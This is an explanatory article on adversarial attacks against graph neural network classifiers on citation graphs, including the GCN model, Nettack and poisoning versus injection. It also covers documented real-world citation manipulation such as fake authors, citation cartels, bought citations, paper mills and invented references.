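# Adversarial manipulation of citation networks and graph-based classifiers

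## Citation graphs, node classifiers and the kinds of attack

A citation network, or citation graph, is a network in which each node is a scientific paper and each link is a citation from one paper to another. Computer scientists use these graphs to build and test node classifiers, which are models that assign each node a label, most often the paper's research field, based on the paper's words and links. Universities, funders and publishers count the links and treat the totals as evidence about papers, researchers and journals. Both uses assume that papers cite the work they drew on, and both can give misleading results when someone adds citations or entire papers for another purpose.

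Since 2018, machine-learning researchers have altered copies of public citation graphs and measured how far a classifier's accuracy falls. These benchmark experiments do not change the real scientific record. Separately, investigators have documented manipulation in journals and databases by people who seek money or promotion and usually have no classifier to fool.

### A citation graph in numbers

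Two matrices describe a citation graph of $N$ papers. The adjacency matrix $A$ has one row and one column per paper, with $A_{ij}=1$ if a link joins papers $i$ and $j$ and 0 otherwise. A paper's degree is the number of links it has. Each row of the content matrix $X$ is one paper's content vector, a list of $D$ numbers that summarises its text. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018), the first study of attacks on neural networks for such graphs, used this notation. Some papers have known labels, and the classifier has to predict the rest.

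Citations have a direction, since the newer paper normally cites the older one, but most benchmark experiments ignore it. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) treated every citation as a two-way link because its method did not naturally support directed ones. *Open Graph Benchmark* (2020), a collection of larger test graphs, did the same for simplicity in its first results on a citation graph. This makes $A$ symmetric, so a paper's neighbours include both the papers it cites and the papers that cite it. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, objects that this discards information about who influences whom. Ignoring direction also lets a simulated attacker make changes that citation direction and publication dates would prevent a real author from making.

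### The graph convolutional network

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that computes each node's representation by combining it with those of its neighbours. The model that most of the attack literature starts from is the graph convolutional network, or GCN, which Kipf and Welling introduced. Each of its layers applies one rule:

$$H^{(l+1)}=\sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\,\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

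Each row of the matrix $H^{(l)}$ is one paper's representation after $l$ layers, and $H^{(0)}$ is $X$. The matrix $\tilde A = A + I_N$ is the adjacency matrix $A$ plus the identity matrix $I_N$, whose diagonal of ones links every paper to itself and so keeps the paper's own content in the calculation. $\tilde D$ is a diagonal matrix whose entry $\tilde D_{ii}=\sum_j \tilde A_{ij}$ is the number of links of paper $i$, including its link to itself. $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of weights learned in training and shared by all papers. The function $\sigma$ acts on each number separately and is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

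For a single paper $i$, the rule is a weighted sum. The network takes the representations of $i$ and every neighbour $j$, divides each by $\sqrt{\tilde D_{ii}\tilde D_{jj}}$, adds them up, multiplies by $W^{(l)}$ and applies $\sigma$. Suppose a paper has two neighbours, an obscure one with no other links and a popular one with eleven links in all. The paper's own content has weight 1/3. The obscure neighbour has a larger weight than that, $1/\sqrt{3\times 2}$ or about 0.41, while the popular one has a weight of only $1/\sqrt{3\times 12}$, about 0.17.

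The standard model stacks two layers:

$$Z=\text{softmax}\left(\hat A\;\text{ReLU}\left(\hat A X W^{(0)}\right)W^{(1)}\right),\qquad \hat A=\tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\tilde D^{-1/2}$$

Softmax turns each row of scores into probabilities that sum to one, so $Z_{ic}$ is the probability that paper $i$ belongs to class $c$, and the model predicts the most probable class. After the first layer, each row combines a paper's features with those of its neighbours. The second layer combines these rows again, which brings in the neighbours' neighbours. Changing one paper's links can therefore change the predicted label of another paper, even if that other paper's text and references stay the same.

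Training adjusts the weights to minimise the cross-entropy loss, $-\sum_i \ln Z_{i,y_i}$, where the sum runs over the papers with known labels and $y_i$ is the true label of paper $i$. The loss is large when the model gives the true label a low probability. Kipf and Welling used only 20 labelled papers per class, but training also used the content and links of all the other papers. With this setup, the GCN classified 81.5% of test papers correctly on Cora, a graph of computer science papers, compared with 55.1% for a neural network that used the text alone. Models with two or three layers gave the best results in their tests.

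### Homophily

Averaging over neighbours helps only if neighbours are alike. Homophily is the tendency of linked nodes to share a label or similar content, and citation graphs have a good deal of it because papers mostly cite work in their own field. The usual measure is the share of links that join two papers with the same label:

$$h=\frac{\text{number of links whose two papers share a label}}{\text{number of links}}$$

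*Large Scale Learning on Non-Homophilous Graphs* (2021) reports $h$ between 0.74 and 0.81 for the three small citation graphs that most attack studies use. Having few classes inflates $h$, since with three equally common labels a third of randomly placed links would match by chance. The paper therefore includes a second measure that discounts matches due to class sizes alone. It gives 0.77 for Cora, 0.66 for PubMed, 0.63 for CiteSeer and 0.42 for the much larger ogbn-arxiv, which has 40 classes. The order of the graphs also depends on the correction used. PubMed has a larger raw share of same-label links than CiteSeer, but on the "unbiased" measure in *Revisiting Graph Homophily Measures* (2024), CiteSeer scores 0.85 and PubMed 0.77.

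Because an attacker may not know the labels, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022) define homophily by content in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*. They call a paper homophilous if its content vector is similar to the weighted sum of its neighbours' vectors. This definition needs no labels, so a defender can also use it to look for links that seem out of place.

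Averaging over neighbours harms classification where homophily is low. Bahi gives the example of fraud networks, in which fraudulent accounts connect to honest ones for cover and averaging blurs the difference between them. Before anyone had run attacks on citation graphs, it was unclear whether relying on neighbours would make a classifier easier or harder to attack. Zügner and colleagues pointed out that a prediction based on many papers might be harder to disturb than one based on a single paper, but also that a change to one paper might affect the predictions for many others.

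### The benchmark graphs

Four citation graphs recur in the literature. The figures below for Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed come from Kipf and Welling, and the size of ogbn-arxiv comes from *A Probabilistic Model for Node Classification in Directed Graphs* (2025). The last column is the raw share $h$.

| Graph | Papers | Links | Labels | Numbers per content vector | Same-label links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
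| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 7 | 1,433 | 0.81 |
| CiteSeer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 6 | 3,703 | 0.74 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 3 | 500 | 0.80 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 169,343 | 1,166,243 | 40 | 128 | 0.66 |

Cora's seven labels are topics within machine learning, including neural networks, genetic algorithms and reinforcement learning. CiteSeer's six labels are areas of computer science, such as databases and information retrieval. *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (2025) lists both sets. PubMed's papers are about diabetes, and its three labels are types of the disease (*GraphInfer-Bench*, 2026). In all three graphs, the content vector is a "bag of words", which has one position for each word in a fixed vocabulary and does not record word order.

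The ogbn-arxiv dataset is more like a real classification job than the older graphs. It covers computer science papers on the preprint server arXiv, and its 40 labels are subject areas that the papers' authors and arXiv's moderators chose. Each paper's content vector is the average of the 128-number representations of the words in its title and abstract. The dataset also includes the titles and abstracts, which makes it a text-attributed graph (a graph whose nodes carry readable text). Researchers train on papers from 2017 or earlier, tune on papers from 2018, and test on papers from 2019 onwards, whereas the older graphs use random splits. On this test, a text-only network got 55.5% of labels right and a GCN got 71.7%.

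These graphs are sparse. *GraphIP-Bench* (2026) puts the average number of links per paper at 3.9 for Cora, 2.8 for CiteSeer and 4.5 for PubMed, so a handful of added links can outnumber a typical paper's genuine ones. Published sizes vary a little. *GraphIP-Bench* counts 5,278 links in Cora because it counts each linked pair once. For ogbn-arxiv it reports only 667,793 links, with a same-label share of 0.70, which does not agree with the other sources. Some studies use a version of CiteSeer with 3,186 papers, so accuracy figures from two papers that both name "CiteSeer" may refer to slightly different data.

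### An attack as an optimisation problem

An attacker wants the classifier to be wrong and can make only a limited number of changes. Write $f_\theta$ for the classifier with trained weights $\theta$, $y$ for the true labels, and $A'$ and $X'$ for the altered graph. The attacker then looks for

$$\max_{A',\,X'}\;\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}\big(f_\theta(A',X'),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i<j}|A_{ij}-A'_{ij}|+\sum_{i,k}|X_{ik}-X'_{ik}|\le\Delta$$

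The number $\Delta$ is the budget. The left-hand sum counts the links that the attacker added or removed, counting each pair of papers once. The right-hand sum counts changes to the content vectors. If these vectors contain only zeros and ones, that is the number of words switched on or off. Many studies change only links.

$\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}$ is the loss the attacker tries to raise. It can be the training loss, but Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) argue in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* that this is a poor choice, because a higher cross-entropy does not always mean a more successful attack. When the target is a single paper, they prefer the margin, which is the classifier's score for the true label minus its highest score for any wrong label. The attack succeeds once the margin falls below zero. When the target is a whole test set, averaging the margins can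 lead the attacker to waste budget on papers that the classifier already gets wrong.

An attacker can rarely solve the problem exactly. A link either exists or does not, so the attacker cannot refine an attack in small steps, as one can by adjusting pixel brightness in an image. Cora alone has 3,665,278 pairs of papers, and almost seven trillion ways to change two of those pairs. Practical attacks therefore rely on approximate searches, and a failed search does not prove that no successful attack exists. Ruling out every attack within a stated budget requires a certificate, which is a proof that none of them can change a given prediction.

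### How attacks differ

Timing separates evasion from poisoning. In an evasion attack the change comes after training, so $\theta$ stays as it was on the clean graph. In a poisoning attack the change comes before training and the classifier learns from corrupted data. The formula then contains a second optimisation, because $\theta$ is itself the result of minimising the training loss on $A'$ and $X'$:

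$$\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\;\mathcal L_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(A',X'),\,y\big)$$

Poisoning is harder to compute than evasion because the attacker has to anticipate how every candidate change will affect training. Zügner and colleagues nonetheless considered it more realistic for the usual benchmarks, where the papers to be labeled are already in the graph during training and any change to them affects what the model learns. Evasion suits a classifier that is trained once and then applied to new papers. Chen and colleagues work in that setting, with test papers that were absent from training.

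Attacks also differ in how much they aim to damage. A targeted attack tries to change the label of one or a few chosen papers, while an untargeted attack tries to lower accuracy across the whole graph. Their budgets are not comparable, because Mujkanovic and colleagues set the budget for a single target as a percentage of its degree and the budget for the whole graph as a percentage of all links. A budget of 100% allows four changes for a paper with four links, while a budget of 5% allows 271 changes across Cora. Within targeted attacks, Zügner and colleagues distinguish a direct attack, which alters the target paper itself, from an influencer attack, which alters only other papers and affects the target through the network.

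What the attacker is allowed to touch matters as much. A modification attack changes the links or content of papers already in the graph. An injection attack adds new papers, with their own content and links, and leaves every existing paper and link as it was.

Chen and colleagues describe injection by enlarging both matrices. The adjacency matrix gains one row and one column for each new paper, which record its links to old papers and to other new ones. The content matrix gains one row for each new paper's content vector. All the original entries of $A$ and $X$ stay the same. The budget changes too: it limits the number of new papers and the number of links each may have, and the new content vectors must stay within the range of values that occurs in the real data. In terms of publishing, modification resembles rewriting the reference lists of published papers, and injection resembles getting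 a new paper into the database. Chen and colleagues study injection because altering an existing graph is often too expensive for an attacker.

Finally, attacks differ in how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model's weights, the data and the labels. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge. In the version used in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026), the attacker has the training data and labels but not the model. The attacker then trains a stand-in classifier, called a surrogate model, designs the attack on it, and hopes the attack also works on the real model.

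Researchers use the term "black-box" loosely, as *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem* (2021) points out. Strictly, it should mean that the attacker has no knowledge of the model. Ngo and colleagues take it to mean no access to the model's parameters or to the labels. In *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2020), a black-box attacker has the input data and sometimes the model's predictions, which are a considerable advantage because the attacker can test guesses against them. Attackers also differ in whether they know the defence. In an adaptive attack, the designer knows which defence the attack has to defeat and tailors the attack to it.

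### Citation metrics

Academic evaluation uses citation links without a classifier. A paper's citation count is the number of other papers that cite it. A researcher's h-index is the largest number $h$ such that $h$ of their papers have at least $h$ citations each. A journal's impact factor for a given year is the average number of citations received that year by the articles it published in the previous two years.

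Citation metrics count only incoming citations, so the direction of each link is essential. These metrics are also much easier to influence than a neural network's output. A researcher whose four papers have 9, 5, 4 and 3 citations has an h-index of 3, and one more citation to the last paper, whether freely given or bought, raises it to 4.

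## Fake papers, forced references and paid citations since 2010

In 2010 Cyril Labbé, a French computer scientist, invented a researcher named Ike Antkare. Labbé used a program to generate nonsense papers, made them cite one another and put them online where Google Scholar, Google's search engine for academic literature, would find them. Google Scholar counted their references like any others. Richardson (2025) recalls in *Google Scholar is (still) doing nothing about citation manipulation* that Antkare became one of the most highly cited scientists of all time by Google Scholar's figures.

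Labbé created Antkare's record to show that a database that collects papers automatically may count their references even if no one has checked the papers. Nobody got a job or a grant from that record, but over the next 15 years others exploited the same weakness for gain, and some made a business of it.

### Coerced citations and citation cartels

Citations can also be manipulated in genuine papers. In coerced citation, an editor or reviewer presses an author to add unnecessary references. For a 2012 article in *Science*, Allen Wilhite and Eric Fong surveyed researchers in economics, sociology, psychology and business. About one in five respondents said that an editor had pressed them to add citations to the editor's own journal. Authors awaiting a decision are in a poor position to refuse. *Citation manipulation is on the rise*, from the scholarly publishers' association ALPSP, notes that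 authors may add suggested references even when they consider them unnecessary. An odd reference may therefore mean only that the author complied with such a request.

A citation cartel is a group of journals or researchers who cite each other heavily to raise their metrics. *Detecting anomalous citation groups in journal networks* (Kojaku, Livan and Masuda, 2021) describes the practice among journals as increasingly common. The first case reported by the academic publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen (2016) involved four biomedical journals in 2012. Cartels are harder to spot than journal self-citation because the extra citations come from other journals. In 2016 Thomson Reuters, which then published impact factors, suspended *Applied Clinical Informatics* for distorting the figures of another journal from the same publisher.

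A citation cartel may need very few papers. Enago's *Citation Cartels* describes a review in *Medical Science Monitor* with 490 references, of which 445 were to articles that the journal *Cell Transplantation* published in 2008 and 2009, the two years that count towards a journal's 2010 impact factor. Three of the review's four authors sat on *Cell Transplantation*'s editorial board.

Researchers also form citation cartels. COPE, the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, describes a case in which researchers at three universities used special issues of several journals. Every article in these issues devoted a high proportion of its references to the same researchers, and many devoted all of them. In mathematics, HKU's *Unmasking and Combating Publishing Malpractices 2* reports that citations to the most cited papers often came from authors at the same institution. The citing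 papers regularly appeared in predatory journals, which charge authors fees and do little or no reviewing.

### References added only to metadata

Publishers supply databases with a machine-readable metadata file for each article, which lists its title, authors and references. A database that relies on this file will count every reference in it, even one that readers won't find in the article itself. Retraction Watch's *How thousands of invisible citations sneak into papers* (2023) describes a study that found such references, largely in one publisher's journals. They raised the citation counts in Dimensions, a large citation database.

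A paper's reference list generally stays fixed after publication, but publishers can still change the list in its metadata by resubmitting the file as often as they like.

### Two more fictional authors

In 2024 Richardson and a colleague created a Google Scholar profile for a cat, Larry Richardson. According to The Publication Plan's *Citation manipulation* (2024), they listed papers under the cat's name and cited them in fake papers posted on ResearchGate, a website for sharing research. Larry became the most cited cat on Google Scholar. Google removed the cat's citations within a week of the news coverage. Richardson complained that a year later it had not removed any of the citations from fake papers that the same investigators had identified as bought.

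The evidence that citations were for sale was weak until 2024. Some researchers had received emails offering a fee for citing certain articles, but these could have been scams. In *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (2024), Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues confirmed that citations were for sale by buying some. *Scientific Reports* published a version of the study in 2025.

The preprint begins with a survey on whether Google Scholar's citation counts matter. In May 2023 the team emailed more than 30,000 faculty members at ten highly ranked American and British universities and received 574 replies. Most respondents said they consider citation counts when they evaluate candidates for a job or promotion. Over 60% of those who do got the counts mainly from Google Scholar.

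The response rate was under 2%, and people with strong views on citation metrics may have been more likely to answer. The survey is good evidence that hundreds of academics at leading universities consider citation counts, and that many of them use Google Scholar. It cannot show what share of all faculty do so, or how much weight a hiring committee gives the counts. It also did not cover universities outside this small group, where the pressures may differ.

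The team then collected about 1.6 million Google Scholar profiles and looked for authors whose citations had suddenly jumped. They chose five suspicious authors for close study and compared each with an author of similar field, career length and output. In the year their citations peaked, the suspicious authors had on average 96% fewer citations in Scopus, which covers only selected journals, than in Google Scholar. For the comparison authors, the difference was 43%.

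Ten papers each cited the same 45 works by one of the suspicious authors. Of the 50 papers that cited the five authors most heavily, 18 listed the author's works in the bibliography but never mentioned them in the text. One of these was two pages long and had a single reference in its text, but its bibliography listed 29 works by the suspicious author. The team picked the five authors for their irregular records, so these figures illustrate what manipulation can look like but do not measure how common it is.

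The investigators invented an author and a university to see how easily an outsider could produce such a record. They had ChatGPT write 20 papers on fake news, and the papers cited only the invented author's work so that no real scientist would benefit. The team could not open an account on arXiv, which requires an institutional email address or an endorsement from another scientist. ResearchGate accepted the papers at once, and the preprint servers Authorea and OSF accepted them after two days of checks.

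Google Scholar soon credited the fictional author with 380 citations and an h-index of 19. Some of these citations were to papers that did not exist, whose made-up titles the team had added to some bibliographies. Google Scholar listed these titles as works by the fictional author and counted the citations to them. The profile ranked 36th among researchers who listed "Fake News" as an interest.

Authorea deleted the account and its papers two weeks after they went public. The citations remained on Google Scholar, so a citation count can include papers that an evaluator can no longer inspect. Of the articles that cited the five suspicious authors, 32% had disappeared from the sites that hosted them, though the investigators could not tell whether the sites or the uploaders had removed them.

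### Fifty bought citations

One of the suspicious profiles led the team to a citation mill, a business that sells citations placed in other papers. They bought 50 citations for the fictional author, and these appeared across five papers. Four of the papers discussed the politics of fake news but were published one after another in a special issue of a journal that mainly publishes chemistry. In two of the five papers, the text mentioned none of the works in the bibliography, and in the other three it omitted between 69% and 90% of them.

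The seller apparently had customers besides the fictional author. All five papers cited the same 18 works by another researcher, and three of them cited the same 23 works by yet another. Among the journal's other papers from that year, the team found eight that cited the same 33 works by one author. Combining several customers' orders in one paper presumably saves the seller work, and it also leaves a repeated block of references.

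The purchase proved that a seller could deliver, but a single order is weak evidence of the market's size. Ibrahim and colleagues also point out that citation networks do not record payment. The graph would look the same if a friend had added the same 50 references for free. A pattern of links can justify an investigation, but proving that someone paid requires other evidence, such as a message, an invoice or, in this case, the investigators' own purchase.

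### The citation concentration index

Bought citations tend to arrive in bulk, and Ibrahim and colleagues proposed a measure of this called the citation concentration index, or $c^2$-index. A researcher's $c^2$-index is the largest number $n$ such that $n$ papers each cite at least $n$ of the researcher's works. It resembles the h-index, but counts citing papers instead of cited ones.

Suppose seven papers cite a researcher. Their bibliographies list 5, 4, 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1 of the researcher's works, for a total of 16 citations. Three papers cite the researcher at least three times, but there are not four papers that do so at least four times, so the $c^2$-index is 3. Those three papers supply 12 of the 16 citations, which gives a $c^2$-percentage of 75%. The adjusted index multiplies the two:

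$$c^2_{\text{adj}}=3\times\frac{12}{16}=2.25$$

A researcher who received the same 16 citations from 16 different papers would have a $c^2$-index of 1 and an adjusted index of 1.

The adjustment helps avoid flagging famous scientists. Authors often cite several works by a leading figure in one paper, and some Nobel laureates have a $c^2$-index above 40. But bulk citations are only a small part of laureates' total citations, and no laureate in the study had an adjusted index above 2. The team calculated the index from Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of more than 200 million papers, and found 14,441 scientists with an adjusted index of at least 2 and 485 with at least 5. Four scientists known from public scandals over citations or publishing scored above 5.

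Four known cases are too few to show how often the index would miss a manipulator or wrongly flag an honest researcher, and the team cautions that a high score does not prove misconduct. Small purchases would be especially easy to miss. If a researcher with 1,000 citations from 1,000 different papers buys 50 more, ten in each of five papers, the $c^2$-index rises from 1 to 5. But those five papers supply under 5% of all the citations, so the adjusted index falls from 1 to about 0.24, and the record looks less suspicious by this measure than it did before the purchase.

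### Boosting services on ResearchGate

The trade continued after the preprint appeared. In April 2025 Richardson saw an advertisement offering 100 Google Scholar citations for $300, with a link to the profile of an apparent client whose yearly citations had risen from 135 in 2023 to 1,223 in 2024. Many of these citations came from two fake journals, which hosted 385 different articles when Richardson downloaded them. Around 3,000 references appeared in more than one article, and Richardson estimated, very roughly, that the operation had served dozens of clients and perhaps hundreds. Dates in a citation graph can also be false. One article dated 2015 discussed ChatGPT, which came out in 2022.

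A single upload to ResearchGate may be enough to raise a paper's citation count. In *From Content Creation to Citation Inflation*, Al-Sinani and Mitchell (2025) had ChatGPT write a paper citing at least three papers they suspected of being fake. They uploaded it to the site under invented names, with notices on the title page and at the end saying it was an experiment. The suspect papers' citation counts rose within 24 hours. This was a single test over a short period, and other changes on the site could have contributed.

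A larger study began when a researcher found a paper that falsely named them as an author. In *Citation Farming on ResearchGate*, Erdoğan, Daniel and colleagues (2026) traced the paper to an account whose owner did not seem to exist elsewhere, then found four similar accounts. Together the five had uploaded 2,988 papers. Some appeared to be genuine older papers, which the accounts had apparently uploaded again to claim co-authorship. Most of the papers since 2022 seemed to be written by a language model. The team thinks about 1,000 of the papers served to boost citations and the rest made the accounts look credible.

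The team searched for papers with identical reference lists. Two researchers in the same field may cite many of the same works, but they would hardly ever produce the same list. The search found 240 groups of papers whose lists matched. For some of the cited authors, a large share of their ResearchGate citations came from these groups. The highest share was 81%, though that author had only 27 citations, 22 of them from the groups. For another author, the share was 51%, or 224 of 436 citations.

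The team could collect only about a quarter of the references because of how ResearchGate loads its pages. This probably hid some suspicious references. It may also have created false matches, since two lists can agree in the available part and differ in the rest. For comparison, the team ran the same search on almost 35,000 papers in high-energy physics and found 309 groups, or about 0.9 per 100 papers, compared with 8 per 100 on ResearchGate. Most of the physics groups involved few papers or few shared references, and many arose because the physics data leave out references to papers outside the collection.

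Even a true match does not identify the customer, because sellers can add unrelated authors to a reference list to make it look more natural. Erdoğan and colleagues stress that appearing in a group does not prove involvement. The Scientist's *Fake authors, real citations* describes a similar case, in which researchers found plagiarised articles on several preprint servers under the names of nonexistent authors. The articles seemed designed to raise someone's citation count. The researchers who gained most from the citations denied involvement, and it remained unclear who had uploaded the articles.

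### Suspected paper-mill papers in cancer research

Paper mills produce fraudulent papers or sell authorship. Labbé, quoted in an article on NYU's website, says they can also insert citations into the papers they sell. Adrian Barnett, Baptiste Scancar and colleagues looked for signs of this in 33,159 papers published between 2012 and 2023 in 20 leading molecular cancer journals. They posted the study as a preprint in May 2026 and later published it in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

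The team used a classifier from their earlier work to pick out suspicious papers. In *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) had trained the language model BERT on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 retracted paper-mill papers and the same number of presumably genuine ones. In the new study, the classifier flagged 4,085 papers, or 12.3%. The flagged papers were in 19 of the 20 journals, according to SoylentNews, which reposted *Nature*'s report on the study.

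Rediff reported that flagged papers received 50% to 100% more citations than the others within one to three years of publication, yet had fewer readers. They mostly cited, and were cited by, other flagged papers. The classifier used only titles and abstracts, so it could not have selected these papers for their unusual citations. 许 (2026) adds in *论文工厂造假论文引用量是真论文的两倍，部分期刊影响因子被夸大* that flagged papers supplied 57% of the citations to two of the journals, *Molecular Cancer* and the *Journal of Experimental & Clinical Cancer Research*. They may have raised the second journal's two-year citation rate, a measure similar to the impact factor, by 10% to 21% a year. The journals' publisher said it was reviewing the findings.

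Adam Day, the founder of a company that provides data services to academic publishers, objected that the classifier is known to flag some genuine papers by mistake. It was unclear how much these false positives had affected the results. Barnett replied that the 4,085 papers probably include some genuine studies, but that the sample is large enough for the general patterns to hold.

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 cancer papers come from paper mills. The earlier study's classifier caught 87% of paper-mill papers in tests, so it would flag 87 of the 100. In one test it also flagged about 4% of genuine papers, which would be 36 of the remaining 900, so about 30% of the flagged papers would be genuine. In a second test it flagged only 1% of genuine papers, which would reduce that share to about 9%. Both shares may be too low, because many of the "genuine" test papers came from elite journals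 and from Nordic institutions, and ordinary papers from elsewhere may look more like paper-mill products.

Barnett's reply deals with random errors. If the classifier flagged genuine papers at random, they would make the flagged group look more like the rest, and the real difference in citations would be larger than the measured one. But a large sample does not correct a systematic error. If the classifier tended to flag genuine papers on fashionable topics, those papers would probably have more citations for reasons unrelated to fraud. The readership figures are evidence against this explanation, since such papers should also have more readers. The findings are fairly strong evidence of a pattern across the journals, but a flag on an individual paper is only a reason to check it, as Scancar and colleagues also say of their tool.

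### References to papers that do not exist

Language models sometimes invent references with plausible titles, authors and journals. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues searched for these in nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers and published the results as a letter to *The Lancet* in May 2026. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), one paper in 2,828 contained an invented reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. In total, 4,046 of the 97.1 million references checked were invented, or about one in 24,000, and they appeared in 2,810 papers, according to Particle News' *Audit finds steep rise in fake citations across biomedical papers*.

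Naddaf and Quill, in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, report a higher estimate from a *Nature* analysis, which suggests that tens of thousands of publications from 2025 might include invalid references made by AI. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because the *Lancet* audit covered only open-access biomedical papers and tried to exclude references that were real but badly formatted.

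Invented references seem to be a different problem from the citation trade. A client who buys citations gains only if the seller cites the client's work. An invented reference usually points to no real paper, so it adds to nobody's citation count. The author who included it may have failed to check a language model's output. The rise in invented references therefore should not count as evidence that more people are buying citations.

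In one exception, Google Scholar notified Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, that a dental journal had cited one of his works. He did not recognise the reference. Its title only resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but Google Scholar credited him with the citation. Ibrahim and colleagues' fictional author likewise gained citations to papers that nobody had written.

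Editors disagree about the remedy. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of medical journals, argued in a commentary published with the audit that journals should retract papers with such references, because authors are responsible for everything in their papers. David Resnik, a research-integrity specialist at the US National Institutes of Health, told Retraction Watch that the decision should depend on how much the reference matters to the paper's results. When the audit was done, publishers had taken no action on about 98% of the papers.

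### The practices as changes to a citation graph

Most of these practices add new papers with outgoing citations, which makes them closer to injection attacks than to modification attacks. Someone who controls a new paper can make it cite any number of older ones, but can rarely change the reference lists of papers already in print. Even a coerced citation normally enters the graph with a new paper, because the author adds it before publication. The main exception is metadata, which a publisher can change later. The people who benefit want more incoming citations, so they have little reason to remove links, whereas an attacker who wants to mislead a node classifier may gain from removing them.

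| Practice | Change to the citation graph | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Papers by a fictional author | New papers that cite one another | Ike Antkare; the 20 papers by Ibrahim and colleagues |
| Coerced citation | An extra link from a genuine new paper to an older one | The 2012 survey |
| Citation cartel | Many links from new papers to the work of chosen journals or researchers | The review with 445 references to one journal |
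| Reference added only to metadata | An extra link from a new or existing paper | The references described by Retraction Watch |
| Bought citations | New papers that cite clients' older papers, often in identical blocks | The 50 citations bought by Ibrahim and colleagues |
| Paper-mill citations | New papers with links to other papers from the same mill | Suspected in the cancer journals |
| False claim of co-authorship | A new author name on an existing paper, or a duplicate of the paper | Older papers on ResearchGate |
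| Deletion of a citing paper | None, if the database keeps the paper's links | The papers removed by Authorea |
| Reference invented by a language model | Usually no link to a real paper; occasionally a link to the wrong one | The citation credited to Cabanac |

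## Attacks that add and remove links, from 2018

Suppose a classifier labels a paper by averaging its score with the scores of its neighbours. The paper and its neighbours each score +1 because their content fits the correct field, and every paper from a wrong field scores −1. A positive average gives the correct label and a negative average gives a wrong one. If the paper has $d$ neighbours and an attacker links it to $k$ wrong-field papers, the average is

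$$\frac{(d+1)-k}{(d+1)+k}$$

This is negative only if $k$ is greater than $d+1$, so the attacker needs to add $d+2$ links. For a paper with two neighbours, three added links bring the average to zero and a fourth flips the label. For a paper with ten neighbours, the attacker needs 12 added links. Removing a genuine link also lowers the numerator by one, so a mix of additions and removals works too if it totals $d+2$ changes. Rarely cited papers tend to have few links, which makes them easier targets.

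In a real GCN, an added link has more weight if the new neighbour has few other links, and that paper's own neighbours also influence the classification. An attacker can therefore gain a lot by choosing links carefully. The attacks published since 2018 differ mainly in how they search for the best links.

### Nettack

Nettack, a 2018 attack by Zügner and colleagues, is designed to change the label of one chosen paper. The attacker can add or remove links and switch words on or off in the content vectors. Nettack makes these changes one at a time.

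The attacker begins by training a surrogate model, which is a two-layer GCN without the ReLU function between its layers. Without ReLU, the two weight matrices merge into a single matrix $W$, and the model becomes

$$\text{softmax}\left(\hat A^2XW\right)$$

Softmax does not affect which class has the highest score, so the attacker leaves it out and works with the scores themselves. For a target paper $v_0$ with original class $c_{\text{old}}$, the attacker tries to raise

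$$\mathcal L_s=\max_{c\neq c_{\text{old}}}\big[\hat A^2XW\big]_{v_0,c}-\big[\hat A^2XW\big]_{v_0,c_{\text{old}}}$$

This is the margin with its sign reversed, so the surrogate mislabels the paper once it is positive.

Next, the attacker calculates $\mathcal L_s$ for each permitted change. Adding or removing a link alters only $\hat A^2$, and the target's label depends on just one row of that matrix. Zügner and colleagues derived a formula that updates each entry of the row in a fixed number of steps, however large the graph is. The effect of a word is even easier to calculate, since adding word $i$ to paper $u$ raises the target's score for class $c$, relative to its score for the original class, by $[\hat A^2]_{v_0u}(W_{ic}-W_{ic_{\text{old}}})$. These results are exact for the surrogate but only approximate the effect on the real classifier.

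Nettack then makes the change with the highest score, recalculates the scores, and continues until it has used up the budget. This greedy search is fast, but it can miss two changes that work only in combination.

### Nettack's limits on links and words

Zügner and colleagues imposed two limits to keep the changes inconspicuous. The first concerns the papers' degrees. In many real networks these roughly follow a power law, in which the share of papers with $x$ links is proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$. For the $n$ papers with at least $d_{\min}$ links, the attacker estimates the exponent as

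$$\alpha\approx 1+n\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{d_i}{d_{\min}-\frac12}\right]^{-1}$$

The attacker fits one power law to the original degrees, one to the altered degrees and one to both lists together. If $\ell$ is the log-likelihood of a list under its fitted power law, a change is allowed only if

$$\Lambda=2\left[\ell_{\text{original}}+\ell_{\text{altered}}-\ell_{\text{combined}}\right]<0.004$$

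$\Lambda$ is close to zero when a single power law describes both lists about as well as two separate ones. The threshold is strict, since 95% of pairs of lists drawn at random from the same power law would exceed it. In December 2021, Zügner and colleagues noted that they had corrected a sign in their formula for $\ell$ in both the paper and the code.

The second limit concerns words. The attacker may always remove a word, but may add one only if it fits the words already in the paper. Let $S_u$ be the set of words originally in paper $u$. $E_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ occur together in some paper and 0 otherwise, and $d_j$ is the number of words that occur together with word $j$. The score of a new word $i$ is

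$$p(i\mid S_u)=\frac{1}{|S_u|}\sum_{j\in S_u}\frac{E_{ij}}{d_j}$$

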